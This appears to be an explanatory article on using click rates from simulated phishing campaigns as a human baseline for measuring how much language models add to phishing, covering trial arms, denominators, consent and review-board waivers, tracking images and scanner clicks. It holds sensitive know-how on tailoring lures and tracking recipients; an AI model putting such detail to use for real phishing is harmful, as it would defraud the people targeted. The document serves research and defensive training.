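# Using click rates from phishing field tests as a human baseline for measuring what language models add

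## What a click rate measures and what an uplift trial asks

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a deceptive message, usually an email, to get the recipient to give up a password, open a harmful file or follow a link. The message, including its story and link, is called the lure. In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same lure to many people, while in spear phishing, the attacker tailors it to one recipient, using facts such as the person's job, projects or colleagues. Many organisations send harmless imitations to their own staff to train them or to find out how many would fall for a real attack. A batch of these imitations is a simulated phishing campaign, and its main result is the click rate, the share of recipients who followed the link.

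Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent lures and tailor them to thousands of people. Researchers therefore now use simulated campaigns to send some people lures written by a model and others lures written by a person, and they compare the clicks. The human lures are meant to show how many people would have clicked without the model, but it is not obvious when they do.

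### From sending to click

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany (the Braunschweig trial) that clearly shows the route one imitation email takes. The researchers used 7,741 staff addresses and ran the experiment as part of the university's regular awareness training. The administration and the staff council approved it, but the researchers did not ask each recipient.

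A week before the first lure went out, all staff received a briefing that announced an exercise but not its dates. Over the next two weeks, during working hours, the researchers sent the lures from a server outside the university. The university's spam filter was set to accept mail from that server. Each link ended in a random string of 22 characters, so the server could count clicks without linking them to names. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining that the email was a harmless exercise and how to spot the next one. A week after the last lure, a message told everyone that the exercise was over. The staff count as unwitting recipients here because, although they knew a test was coming, they didn't know which message it would be.

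A phishing email may never arrive because the address is dead, or it may arrive and go unread. The open rate is the share of recipients whose mail program displayed the message, according to the sender's system. The click rate can be a share of emails sent, delivered or opened, and the choice changes the number. If 1,000 people receive a phishing email, 500 open it and 40 click, the click rate is 4% of delivered emails and 8% of opened ones.

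The published counts from Braunschweig, which include no opens, show the effect on real data.

| Lure | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per email sent | Clicks per email delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear, AI-written | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Spear, human-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

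Czybik and colleagues chose to calculate click rates per delivered email, but one of their four headline rates, 10.0% for AI-written spear phishing, is per email sent (330 clicks over 3,310 emails). Per delivered email, it is 10.4%. The error is small and does not affect their conclusions. But the choice of denominator can change a comparison between lures, because delivery ranged from 80% to 99% across the four kinds. The AI-written generic lure drew 82% as many clicks as the human-written one per email sent, and 91% as many per email delivered.

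A click comes early in an attack, before a password is stolen or an account emptied. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, ran a trial with 101 volunteers. To estimate an attacker's profit, they needed the share of clicks that end in a payoff. They found no credible figure, so they used conversion rates from ordinary online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry. Twice the clicks doesn't necessarily mean twice the damage, because the extra clickers may be people who would stop at the next page.

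Unlike most alternative measures, a click records something a person did. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports how people in a controlled setting judged AI-written messages and what they said they would do with them. It distinguishes those results from the Braunschweig trial, which counted what people did when the message arrived among their own mail. A non-click is harder to interpret because, without open counts, it could come from someone who recognized the lure or someone who was on holiday and never opened the message.

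### What the human rate is for

Take an invented trial on 2,000 employees. A computer picks 1,000 of them at random to receive a human-written lure, and the other 1,000 get an AI-written one. Each group is an arm of the trial. In the human arm 40 people click, and in the AI arm 60. The click rates are 4% and 6% of emails sent:

- difference: 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points
- ratio: 6% ÷ 4% = 1.5

The difference gives the number of extra clicks, here 20 for every 1,000 emails. The ratio gives the proportional gain but doesn't show the starting rate. Going from 4 clicks per 1,000 to 6 and going from 400 to 600 are both ratios of 1.5, though the first adds 2 clicks and the second adds 200. A gain of 2 points on a rate of 40% is a ratio of only 1.05. A claim that AI "increases clicks by half" therefore means little without the human rate. Some papers instead give an odds ratio, which divides clickers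 by non-clickers in each arm before comparing the arms. In the invented trial it is 1.53, close to the plain ratio. At 400 and 600 clicks per 1,000 it is 2.25, and a reader who mistakes it for the plain ratio will overrate the lure.

Randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which lure, spreads habitual clickers, people on leave and suspicious engineers roughly equally across both arms, so the gap in click rates can be credited to the lure. Chance still leaves some imbalance. With 1,000 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference, meaning the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. The invented trial is therefore compatible with almost no effect and with one nearly twice as large as it found. Two equally good lures would produce a gap at least this wide about 4% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines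 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for trials of AI's effects on people, sets the threshold for a new causal claim at 0.5%.

Without a human arm, a 10% click rate for AI-written lures would not measure what AI added. The same people might have clicked on human-written lures at a rate of 4%, 10% or 24%. AI's contribution is the difference between the rate observed and the rate there would have been without AI. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same recipient at the same time, so the trial needs a comparison group to estimate the second rate.

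In the Braunschweig trial, recipients clicked on 10.4% of the AI-written spear phishing emails delivered, compared with 4.1% of the human-written generic emails and 24.2% of the human-written spear phishing emails. The AI-written spear phishing rate was therefore 6.3 points above the generic baseline (a ratio of 2.5) and 13.9 points below the spear phishing baseline (a ratio of 0.43). The comparison with generic phishing changes both the writer and the tailoring. The AI-written generic lure did no better than the human-written one, which suggests that the gain came from the tailoring. However, most of the generic lures went to staff about whom the researchers had found nothing public, so the recipients differed as well.

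Heiding and colleagues found a similar pattern among their volunteers. Adapted spam drew clicks from 12% of its recipients, while emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each drew clicks from 54%. AI therefore added about 42 percentage points compared with the spam, but nothing compared with the experts.

The human baseline is the click rate of lures written by people without a language model, and it is only as informative as the description of those people and their tools. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run similar trials, and one of them pointed out that a control group always has some technology available. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures its gain over autocomplete. A phisher without a language model likewise has old templates, a search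 engine and machine translation. Paskov and colleagues also distinguish two terms that others mix up. A control is the comparison group inside a study, and a baseline is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A human click rate can serve as either, and one measured earlier or elsewhere can serve as a historical control.

Uplift is the change in success that access to a language model causes, compared with the same task done without it. The word is unfortunate because it implies a gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore prefers "treatment effect" as a main term, which can be positive, negative or zero. It also documents how loosely institutions use "uplift": the RAND Corporation, a research institute, has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute to help for people with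 harmful aims, and OpenAI to improvement from one model version to the next. The word is too well established to drop, but it has to cover negative results, such as the one between the two kinds of spear phishing at Braunschweig.

### Three questions that pass for one

"Does AI make phishing more successful?" could be any of at least three questions, and a trial that settles one may provide no evidence on the others.

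One question is whether AI-written text draws more clicks than human-written text. To test this, researchers collect phishing emails of both kinds and randomly assign recipients to them, as in the Braunschweig trial and the one by Heiding and colleagues. The result applies to the emails tested and generalises less well than it seems to. All 100 human-written spear-phishing emails at Braunschweig came from one senior researcher with experience in phishing, who had five minutes to read up on each target and two minutes to write. Someone less practised, or with more time, might have produced a quite different human click rate, which would have changed how AI compared.

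The question can also be whether a person with AI does better than the same person without it, which is what most people in AI policy mean by uplift. Paskov and colleagues define a human uplift study as one that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, relative to a control group. For phishing, such a study would randomly assign writers to work with or without a model, then send their emails to randomly chosen recipients. The Braunschweig trial randomised only the recipients, and its AI emails had no human writer. Heiding and colleagues did have an arm in which people worked with the AI, and 56% of its recipients clicked. But those people were two of the paper's authors, who touched up drafts that were mostly fine already, and the trial had no arm in which the same two wrote unaided.

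The answers to these two questions can differ widely. If AI text does exactly as well as an expert's, the expert gains nothing from it, but a beginner whose own emails would have drawn a 4% click rate may jump to the expert's level. "No better than human experts" is therefore compatible with a large uplift for nearly everybody who is not an expert. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this capability uplift, meaning that people's skills improve and more of them can mount a sophisticated attack. This uplift is not automatic. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in complete novices who had never used such a tool, and more in the same people six months later.

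Finally, the question can be whether AI achieves the same success with less labour. Rodriguez and colleagues use the term throughput uplift for gains in scale and speed, and they argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that stages which used to demand time and expertise will need far less of both. The results from Heiding and colleagues fit that argument well. Their experts reached a 54.2% click rate at 30 minutes per email, and the automated system reached 53.8% at one minute, so an hour of labour produced about 1 click for the experts and 32 for the system. But each arm had only about 25 people, so the evidence that the click rates are equal is thin, and the true rates could differ by more than 25 points in either direction. Building the tool also took about 260 hours, more than a small campaign would save.

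At Braunschweig, the AI-written emails drew clicks at a lower rate than the human-written spear emails but were cheaper per click. The human-written ones took seven minutes each, or about half an hour of a researcher's time per click. The AI-written ones cost less than 3 cents each, or about 30 cents per click. An attacker who needs one particular person's account should care about the click rate, while one who will settle for any account in the building should care about the price of a click and would pick the AI. A claim about cost still needs the human click rate, because spam was cheap long before language models, and without that rate it's impossible to tell whether cheap emails are succeeding.

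Each of the three questions requires different human data. Comparing texts requires human lures of the same type as the AI ones, sent to the same sort of people. Comparing writers with and without a model's help requires the click rate those writers reach unaided. Comparing effort requires the hours spent as well as the click rate. Organisations already hold many human click rates from real inboxes, most of them collected to train staff. The remaining issue is when these rates can be used to answer any of the three questions.

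## Getting permission to test people who have not agreed

Researchers who experiment on people normally have to ask them first. The Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2019), governs federally funded research on people in the United States. Among other things, it requires researchers to tell people before they agree that this is research, what it is for, what will happen and for how long, what the risks are, and that they may refuse or leave without penalty. An honest consent form for a phishing trial would therefore state that an imitation phishing email will arrive in the next two weeks and that the researchers will record whether the recipient follows the link. Anyone who signed it would watch for the email, so the trial would measure how well people spot phishing when they expect it.

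*To Deceive or not to Deceive*, a paper on the ethics of phishing research, notes that people behave differently when they know they are being monitored, but researchers who monitor people without telling them face accusations of breaking the law. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz treat ethics and accuracy as conflicting requirements. They call an experiment accurate if one can argue that its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that of a real attack. An experiment with full consent fails this test because alert recipients click less. Requiring consent also excludes people who are on leave or too busy to answer the invitation, and the busy people may be the most likely to click without thinking.

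Some researchers avoid testing people who have not agreed. *Engineered Persuasion* surveyed consenting workers instead, because a field test would have meant sending highly personalised deceptive messages to real workplaces. Researchers who want to measure clicks from unwitting recipients need permission from someone other than the recipients.

### When a review board can waive consent

In the United States that somebody is usually an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that vets research on human subjects. Section 46.116(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a board waive consent if it finds, and records, that:

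- the study carries minimal risk at most;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably do without that either;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare;
- the subjects will get further relevant information afterwards, "whenever appropriate".

*Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization*, a guide for researchers at the University of Nebraska's medical centre (UNMC), defines "minimal risk" as harm or discomfort that is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine examination. Most people with a work email address get real phishing emails, so one more with a harmless link seems to meet this definition easily. UNMC takes "daily life" to mean the average person's, not the subject's, so a researcher there could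 not argue that a bank's payments team can be exposed to more deception because criminals already target it all day. It is harder to say whether daily life includes finding out that you fell for a trick and that a researcher counted it.

A researcher could run a phishing trial with full consent, but it would give the wrong click rate. A board that waives consent under the practicability condition has therefore accepted that a study with a useless result counts as impracticable. CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from an internet research group in San Diego, objects that researchers should first find out how much consent changes behaviour. People who know that someone will watch them for the next hour will probably act differently, but it is less clear that they would keep it up for a year. The post also suggests that a conservative estimate may be good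 enough. That is a reasonable point if the aim is to convince policymakers that phishing works, but it is less persuasive if the aim is to compare two lures, because two rates that are both too low can give a ratio that is too high.

Researchers can easily avoid collecting identifying information in tests of generic phishing, since a server can count clicks without names. Spear phishing requires names and jobs, but researchers don't have to link them to the clicks in their records.

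A board can also use the same five conditions to approve a consent form that leaves something out. This is the usual basis for deception followed by debriefing. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, researchers typically withhold some or all of the study's true purpose, along with the risk of the deception itself. Subjects agree to take part and learn afterwards what the study was about. They are easier to surprise than people who have read a full consent form, but they are still volunteers who know they are in a study.

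Oregon State University expects a complete debriefing "whenever possible", while the federal wording is "whenever appropriate". Telling people is nearly always possible, but whether it is appropriate has been disputed since the first large phishing experiments.

### The Indiana experiment and its aftermath

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005; final version 2007) describes an experiment at Indiana University in April 2005. The experiment measured how much more often people fall for a message that seems to come from a friend. The researchers collected friendships from social network sites and matched the names against the university's address book, because their approval covered only Indiana students. They sent 487 students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend, and sent 94 the same message from an invented person with a university address. The link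 led to a site that plainly did not belong to the university but asked for the student's university password. The university's login service checked each password, so the researchers could tell whether it was genuine without storing it.

Of the students who got the email from a "friend", 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) of those who got it from a stranger. Both rates measure password entry, so neither can serve as a baseline for clicks.

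The review board exempted the collection of public data from oversight and gave the phishing itself a full review. It waived consent because briefing the students would have changed the outcome. (The paper cites section 46.116(d), where the waiver conditions then stood. Today that paragraph deals with consent to storing data and tissue samples.)

A debriefing email then told everyone about the experiment and invited them to comment anonymously on a blog. The study had involved 1,731 people, including 921 who received a lure and 810 whose addresses the researchers had used as the sender. Thirty of them (1.7%) complained to the campus support centre, and seven asked to leave the study, which the researchers allowed. The blog drew 440 posts before the researchers closed it after three days. Most posts were supportive, but angry posters called the experiment unethical, fraudulent or useless and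 wanted the researchers fired, prosecuted or expelled. Many students believed that someone had hacked their email account. No poster admitted falling for the lure, though some wrote on behalf of friends who had. The researchers spent a lot of effort removing abuse, some of it from outsiders attacking the students who had complained.

Complaints are a poor measure of harm, although Jagatic and colleagues are right that 30 is a small number. If hundreds of people gave away a password and none would admit it even anonymously, those who felt worst may have been the least likely to contact a support centre.

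In *Designing ethical phishing experiments* (2007), the psychologist Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson, who had worked on the Indiana experiment, argue that a fake attack does not damage a subject's welfare as long as the researchers protect whatever the subject gives away. They also argue that it violates no right, because the regulations permit deception and waived consent, and the right to know the truth is not absolute. This second argument is close to circular. The regulations permit a waiver only if it does not harm the subjects' rights, so citing the regulations cannot show that those rights are unharmed.

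More surprisingly, Finn and Jakobsson suggest that when people are tested in the course of their everyday lives, the debriefing itself may be what hurts them, and researchers may then be justified in leaving it out. CAIDA replies that this amounts to deceiving people completely because they would be upset to learn of the deception.

The Indiana experiment offers some support to both sides. The anger came in the first hours after the debriefing message, as Finn and Jakobsson would expect. But some of the students whose addresses the researchers had spoofed were already worried by then. Friends had told them about the strange emails, they thought their computers had a virus, and some may have changed their passwords and installed antivirus software for nothing. Without a debriefing, they would have gone on believing they had a virus, and nobody could have asked to leave the study because nobody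 would have known about it.

### Approval through the employer

Many European institutions have no review board, including the university in the Braunschweig trial and the researchers' own institute. Czybik and colleagues describe in their ethics appendix how they got permission instead. European privacy law required approval from the data protection officers at both institutions. The university's security officer and its administration, including the presidency, reviewed the design. The researchers did not ask for consent because the staff council, which employees elect to protect their working conditions, had approved the university's phishing exercises as mandatory training.

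As conditions of approval, the administration and the council insisted on advance notice, although the researchers knew it would bias the result. The council also required that nobody be able to link a click to a person, so that no manager could punish an employee for clicking.

That second condition made it impossible for people to withdraw. To delete one person's result, the researchers would have needed a list of which link had gone to whom, and a manager could have used the same list to find careless staff. Czybik and colleagues chose anonymity because an employee's job may be at stake. They present this as one possible compromise, not as a template, and do not think that either anonymity or the right to withdraw always comes first. The Indiana researchers had made the opposite choice, which allowed seven people to withdraw.

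Anonymity only explains why nobody could withdraw after the campaign, though. Staff could have declined beforehand without anyone learning who clicked, because the researchers could have sent everyone who declined the same link and not counted the clicks on it. The mandatory status of the training ruled this out. A university could keep the training mandatory and still let staff keep their clicks out of the research, but the sample would be smaller.

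Czybik and colleagues justify going without consent by appealing to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. They rely on its principle of beneficence, roughly that research should do as much good and as little harm as possible. They argue that their trial added little risk because the generic emails would have gone out anyway, and they checked all the emails by hand and removed four with unsuitable content.

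The argument applies better to the generic emails than to the personalised ones, because without the study nobody would have searched the web for each employee's address and had a model write profiles of about 4,000 employees. The Menlo Report also places consent under respect for persons, not beneficence, so showing that the trial did little harm doesn't settle who may agree on the recipients' behalf.

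The harm a campaign does can partly be measured. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) studied an unannounced campaign at a manufacturing company with over 16,000 employees, with the approval of its management and works council. In January 2023 every employee received one of three lures. Of these employees, 4,520 clicked and 3,034 used a button to report the email, and both groups immediately saw an invitation to a questionnaire. Among the 408 who answered, those who had clicked reported significantly more stress and significantly less confidence in their ability to deal with phishing than those who had reported the email. Most nevertheless thought the campaign was a good and effective measure.

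This is evidence of harm, but it does not establish how much of that harm the campaign caused. Stressed people may be more likely to click, which is why the researchers also asked about stress on an average working day. Staff who reported the email saw a message congratulating them, which may have widened the gap by lowering their stress. Only 5.4% of those invited took part, and the study had no group that received no lure. But if clicking does cause stress, a trial of more persuasive lures will upset more people, so a review should consider how many people are expected to click as well as how many emails will be sent.

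The best argument for letting an employer and a staff council decide is that asking each employee may not produce free consent either. The Common Rule requires researchers to minimise coercion and undue influence, and employees may not feel able to refuse a request from their employer's security office. An elected council can refuse or bargain. The council at Braunschweig obtained anonymity for the whole staff, which no employee could have got by declining alone.

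An employees' council that agrees to training has not obviously agreed to research, and the employer has its own interest in the results. Staff representatives also do not always have a veto. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) tested staff at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. Two senior officials approved the research in writing, but the employees' council was only informed. In a company without a council, the only approval comes from the employer, who could punish staff for clicking. Employer approval therefore seems a reasonable substitute for consent when an elected body can refuse and the lures resemble those that staff would get anyway. It is a weaker substitute when the study adds profiling or other intrusions that the training did not need.

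Outside the workplace there may be nobody to give such approval. University of Zurich researchers spent several months posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, to see how often the comments changed minds. The accounts posed as human, some with invented histories such as surviving sexual assault. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project, but it could not give permission on the forum's behalf. Neither the users nor the moderators knew of the experiment, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that a realistic test required unaware users, which is the practicability argument again. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish.

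### What permission does to the click rate

The experiment by Baillon and colleagues gives the best idea of how much a warning can change the click rate. They divided 10,929 ministry employees into four groups of about 2,700, by office unit so that colleagues would not pass the treatment on to other groups. In late 2015, one group received three emails of advice on phishing over three weeks. Another received an imitation phishing email and, the same day, a message revealing that it was fake. A third received both, and the control group received neither. In mid-December, all four groups received a new phishing email linking to a page that asked for their password. The employees learned only afterwards that they had been part of an experiment.

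| Group | Followed the link | Gave a password |
|---|---|---|
| Control | about a third | 22% |
| Advice only | 7 points lower | 6 points lower |
| Earlier imitation only | 9 points lower | 8 points lower |

Advice reduced clicks by roughly a fifth, and an earlier imitation phishing email reduced them by roughly a quarter. Receiving both did little more than the imitation alone. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because the control group had also received some warning. All staff had seen an intranet notice about giving away personal details, and after the first imitation, a notice identifying it as fake went up for everyone in one division, which had 27% of the subjects.

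Czybik and colleagues cite this experiment to argue that their own click rates are a lower bound, since their staff had advance notice. The notice plausibly lowered their rates, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much, because nobody at the ministry was told that a test was coming. One ministry group received general advice about phishing, and another learned that such tests happen from an imitation sent forty days before the next one. The Braunschweig staff received training material and an announcement together, one to three weeks before their lure. It would therefore be wrong to correct the Braunschweig rates by raising them by a quarter.

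A warning can distort a comparison between AI-written and human-written lures, especially if it affects the two arms differently. In the invented trial, the click rates are 4% for the human lure and 6% for the AI lure. If a warning removes a quarter of the clicks in both arms, the rates fall to 3% and 4.5%. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, but the ratio stays at 1.5. If the warning instead removes half the clicks on the human lure, because it looks like the examples in the training material, and a quarter of those on the AI lure, the rates fall to 2% and 4.5%. The ratio rises to 2.25, although neither lure has changed. A concurrent control does not prevent this, because staff in both arms have been warned. The comparison is then fair for warned staff but possibly misleading for everyone else.

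This could have happened at Braunschweig, where the human-written generic lure was adapted from a template used in the university's earlier exercises. Staff who remembered those exercises had practice with that kind of email but not with the AI-written survey invitation.

Getting permission can also change the lures and the sample. The Braunschweig researchers ran their models on local machines, partly because of the university's privacy requirements. In a small test with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the local models did, so an attacker not bound by those requirements might have done better. At Indiana, the approval limited the sample to the university's own students.

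An unannounced campaign stops being a surprise once recipients start talking about it. At Indiana all the lures arrived within three minutes of being sent, and 70% of the successful logins came in the first twelve hours. Sending the lures over two weeks gives word more time to spread, and if one arm goes out later than the other, the later arm's recipients will be warier.

| Route | What it permits | Bias it brings |
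|---|---|---|
| Full informed consent | Tests on people who know what is coming and can leave | Click rates too low; only willing people take part; the gap between arms can move either way |
| Consent with the purpose held back, then debriefing | Tests on volunteers who do not know the true aim | Volunteers may differ from ordinary staff, and they know they are in a study |
| Waiver from a review board, as for Jagatic and colleagues | Unannounced lures to people who never agreed, with results that can be traced and deleted | Little from alertness, but the board may restrict who takes part |
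| Mandatory training with notice, as for Czybik and colleagues | Lures to a whole workforce without individual consent | Click rates probably too low, by an unknown amount; familiar lures may suffer most |
| Employer approval without notice, as for Baillon and colleagues and Schöps and colleagues | Lures to a whole workforce that does not expect them | Closest to an ordinary inbox, though earlier exercises and office talk still put people on guard |

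## Sending the campaign and counting opens and clicks

Once the organisers have permission, they need a list of recipients. An employer can export one from its staff directory, but an outside attacker has to collect addresses. For the Braunschweig trial, Czybik and colleagues collected them as an attacker would. They took some addresses from public web pages, guessed others from common names and checked the guesses with a search engine. About a tenth of their emails failed to arrive. A staff directory should have fewer dead addresses, but it includes people who know about the test. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) describe a year-long campaign at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company. They left out the IT security department and anyone else who knew what the lures would contain.

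It's best to find dead addresses before assigning anyone to an arm. An ordinary message sent in advance, such as a training notice, will identify them because it bounces from addresses that no longer exist.

### Assigning people and sending the emails

A computer then assigns each person to an arm at random. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company drew 14,733 of them at random, randomly split them into twelve nearly equal groups, and sent each person eight imitation phishing emails. The first six went out in random order and at random intervals over a year.

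Random order is important when one person receives several lures, because one lure can change the response to the next. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues analysed 17 campaigns at a large university in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026). Of the staff who clicked in one campaign, 20% clicked in the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of that gap exists because some people habitually click. But the researchers estimate that a click and the training page that follows it together raise the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. A trial that sends each person only one lure avoids the problem.

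Next, the organisers exempt the test emails from the spam filter. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* describes a setting for this, which is needed because the company's filter otherwise allows no exceptions for messages it classifies as phishing with high confidence. Without the setting, test emails can end up in junk folders or a mailbox for administrators, according to Barracuda's *Using Microsoft 365 Defender with Security Awareness Training*. "Delivered" usually means only that the receiving server accepted the email, so a message in a junk folder may count as delivered even if the recipient never saw it.

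Sending a campaign can take a day or several weeks. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, worked with a university whose campaigns normally last one to three days and go out during working hours. The university does not tell its help desk when they will happen. A short campaign leaves less time for word to spread, while a longer one reaches more of the people who were away on the first day. In either case, the emails for all arms should go out over the same period, with each person's sending time drawn at random, so that the Monday morning emails don't all carry the same lure.

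Each link carries its own code, so the server can count someone who clicks three times as one clicker. The code identifies the copy of the email, so if a recipient forwards it to a colleague who clicks, the server attributes the click to the original recipient.

The landing page determines what else the trial can measure. At Braunschweig the link led straight to a warning, so the researchers could not learn who would have typed a password. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, the link led to a page with a form, which recorded that someone had entered data without storing the data, and then showed the warning. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) describe a trial at a large healthcare organisation in which clickers in the control group saw a "page not found" error. An error page gives people less to tell their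 colleagues about, but they don't learn that the email was a test until someone debriefs them.

Clicks after the debriefing don't count, because anyone who reads the lure by then knows about the exercise. At Braunschweig, the first recipients had about three weeks to click before the debriefing, and the last had about one week. This probably made little difference, because most responses tend to come early, as they did at Indiana. Still, it is easy to count clicks for the same number of days after each person receives the email.

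### Counting opens with a hidden image

The server can record a click directly because the browser has to request the page from it. Reading an email doesn't require such a request, so campaign software adds a link to a tiny invisible image on the sender's server, again with a unique code. When the mail program displays the message, it fetches the image, and the server records an open. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) mentions using an empty image of this kind to trace the emails that people received.

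This method can miss real opens and count false ones. Many mail programs block remote images until the reader asks for them, so a person can read the whole email without registering as an open. Other programs fetch images in advance. When its privacy protection is on, Apple's Mail app downloads them in the background after a message arrives, so an email can count as opened even if nobody reads it.

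People who clicked must have seen the email, so they offer a rough check on missed opens. If 40 people clicked and the server recorded opens for only 30 of them, the image caught about 75% of their opens. An analyst could then estimate the true number of opens by dividing the recorded total by 0.75. This assumes that clickers block images as often as everyone else and that no program fetched images in advance. The second assumption is hard to defend in an organisation where many people read email on iPhones.

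### Clicks that no person made

Security software often follows the links in incoming emails to check whether they are dangerous, and the campaign's server may record these visits as clicks. Barracuda warns that Microsoft's link checks cause this problem. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* reports the same suspicion about its email provider, whose checks could have caused people who opened the email without clicking to be counted as clickers.

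Microsoft's setting for simulations also stops Microsoft's own link checks on the addresses that the organisers list, as Barracuda explains. It doesn't affect other companies' scanners, and some scanners act only after a recipient reports the email. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, an automatic system checked every reported email, partly by following links. Unless the organisers exclude such a system's visits, a person who correctly reported the lure can appear in the data as someone who fell for it.

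Analysts look for clicks that a person is unlikely to have made. Typical signs are a visit within a second or two of delivery, a visit from a data centre's network address, or visits to dozens of recipients' links in the same instant. The organisers can also add a few mailboxes that nobody reads to the list, because any click from those must come from a machine. None of the other signs is conclusive on its own, since someone holding a phone can click within seconds, and staff who connect through a company network may all appear to share one address. The analysts should therefore fix the rule for removing clicks before they see which arm has the higher click rate, apply it identically to both arms, and publish the counts with and without the removed clicks.

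False clicks distort a comparison even if they affect both arms equally. If scanners add 2 points to each arm of the invented trial, the rates of 4% and 6% become 6% and 8%. The difference is still 2 points, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.33. If the two lures link to different web domains, a scanner may also check one domain more often, which makes the difference wrong too.

### One campaign, several click rates

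Suppose a company sends 1,000 emails. Forty bounce, and the server records 480 opens and visits to 60 different links. The analysts attribute 20 of those to scanners, which leaves 40 people who clicked, and 12 of them enter a password.

| Stage | Number | Share of sent | Share of delivered | Share of opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 100% | | |
| Delivered | 960 | 96.0% | 100% | |
| Recorded as opened | 480 | 48.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
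| Links visited by people or scanners | 60 | 6.0% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| People who clicked | 40 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| People who entered a password | 12 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The company could report a click rate of 4.0% or 12.5% without falsifying any data. If the tracking image recorded only 75% of real opens and no false ones, about 640 people opened the email, and the click rate per opened email was 6.3%, not 8.3%.

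Published rates sometimes use people as the denominator instead of emails. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails sent, but 32.1% of employees clicked at least once over the eight emails. A trial that sends one lure per person should be compared with the 5.7%. Some measures also count actions other than clicks. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) uses a "phish-prone percentage", the share of employees who "click, open, or otherwise engage" with a test.

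### How a denominator can undo randomisation

Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the moment of assignment, but the people who open one lure may still differ from those who open the other, because the subject line and the sender's name influence who opens each one.

An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Each arm has 500 eager people and 500 wary ones. All the eager people open the email, and 10% of them click. Some of the wary people open it, and 2% of those click. The two emails have equally persuasive text but different subject lines. In the arm with the dull subject line, 100 wary people open the email, and in the arm with the attractive one, 400 do.

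| | Dull subject line | Attractive subject line |
|---|---|---|
| Opens | 600 | 900 |
| Clicks | 50 + 2 = 52 | 50 + 8 = 58 |
| Clicks per email sent | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Clicks per email opened | 8.7% | 6.4% |

The attractive subject line gets more clicks, but its click rate per opened email seems clearly worse. It led wary readers to open the email, and they lowered that rate.

Bethany and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate rates for real lures with either denominator. They compared human-written and AI-written emails on the same themes and reported percentages per recipient. For a lure about a job offer, recipients opened 55% of the human-written emails and 47% of the AI-written ones. For a lure about an upcoming event, they opened 36% and 40%, respectively.

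| Lure | Human, per email sent | AI, per email sent | Ratio | Human, per email opened | AI, per email opened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.08 | 8.2% | 10.2% | 1.25 |
| Upcoming event | 6.7% | 10.3% | 1.55 | 18.5% | 25.6% | 1.39 |

Dividing clicks by opened emails makes the AI's advantage larger for the job offer and smaller for the event. The bias depends on who the subject line attracted, so there is no general correction. A test of whether the body of the email persuades people who read it needs the same subject line and sender in both arms.

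Dividing by delivered emails is safer when emails fail because of dead addresses, which would fail with any lure. It is risky when the lure affects delivery, for example when a filter rejects one arm's wording or domain, because the recipients left in that arm may then work in departments with looser filters. This is a practical concern, since delivery at Braunschweig was unequal across the arms. The standard remedy in medical trials is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. Here that means dividing by emails sent, after removing the dead addresses found before assignment.

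### Absent staff and talkative colleagues

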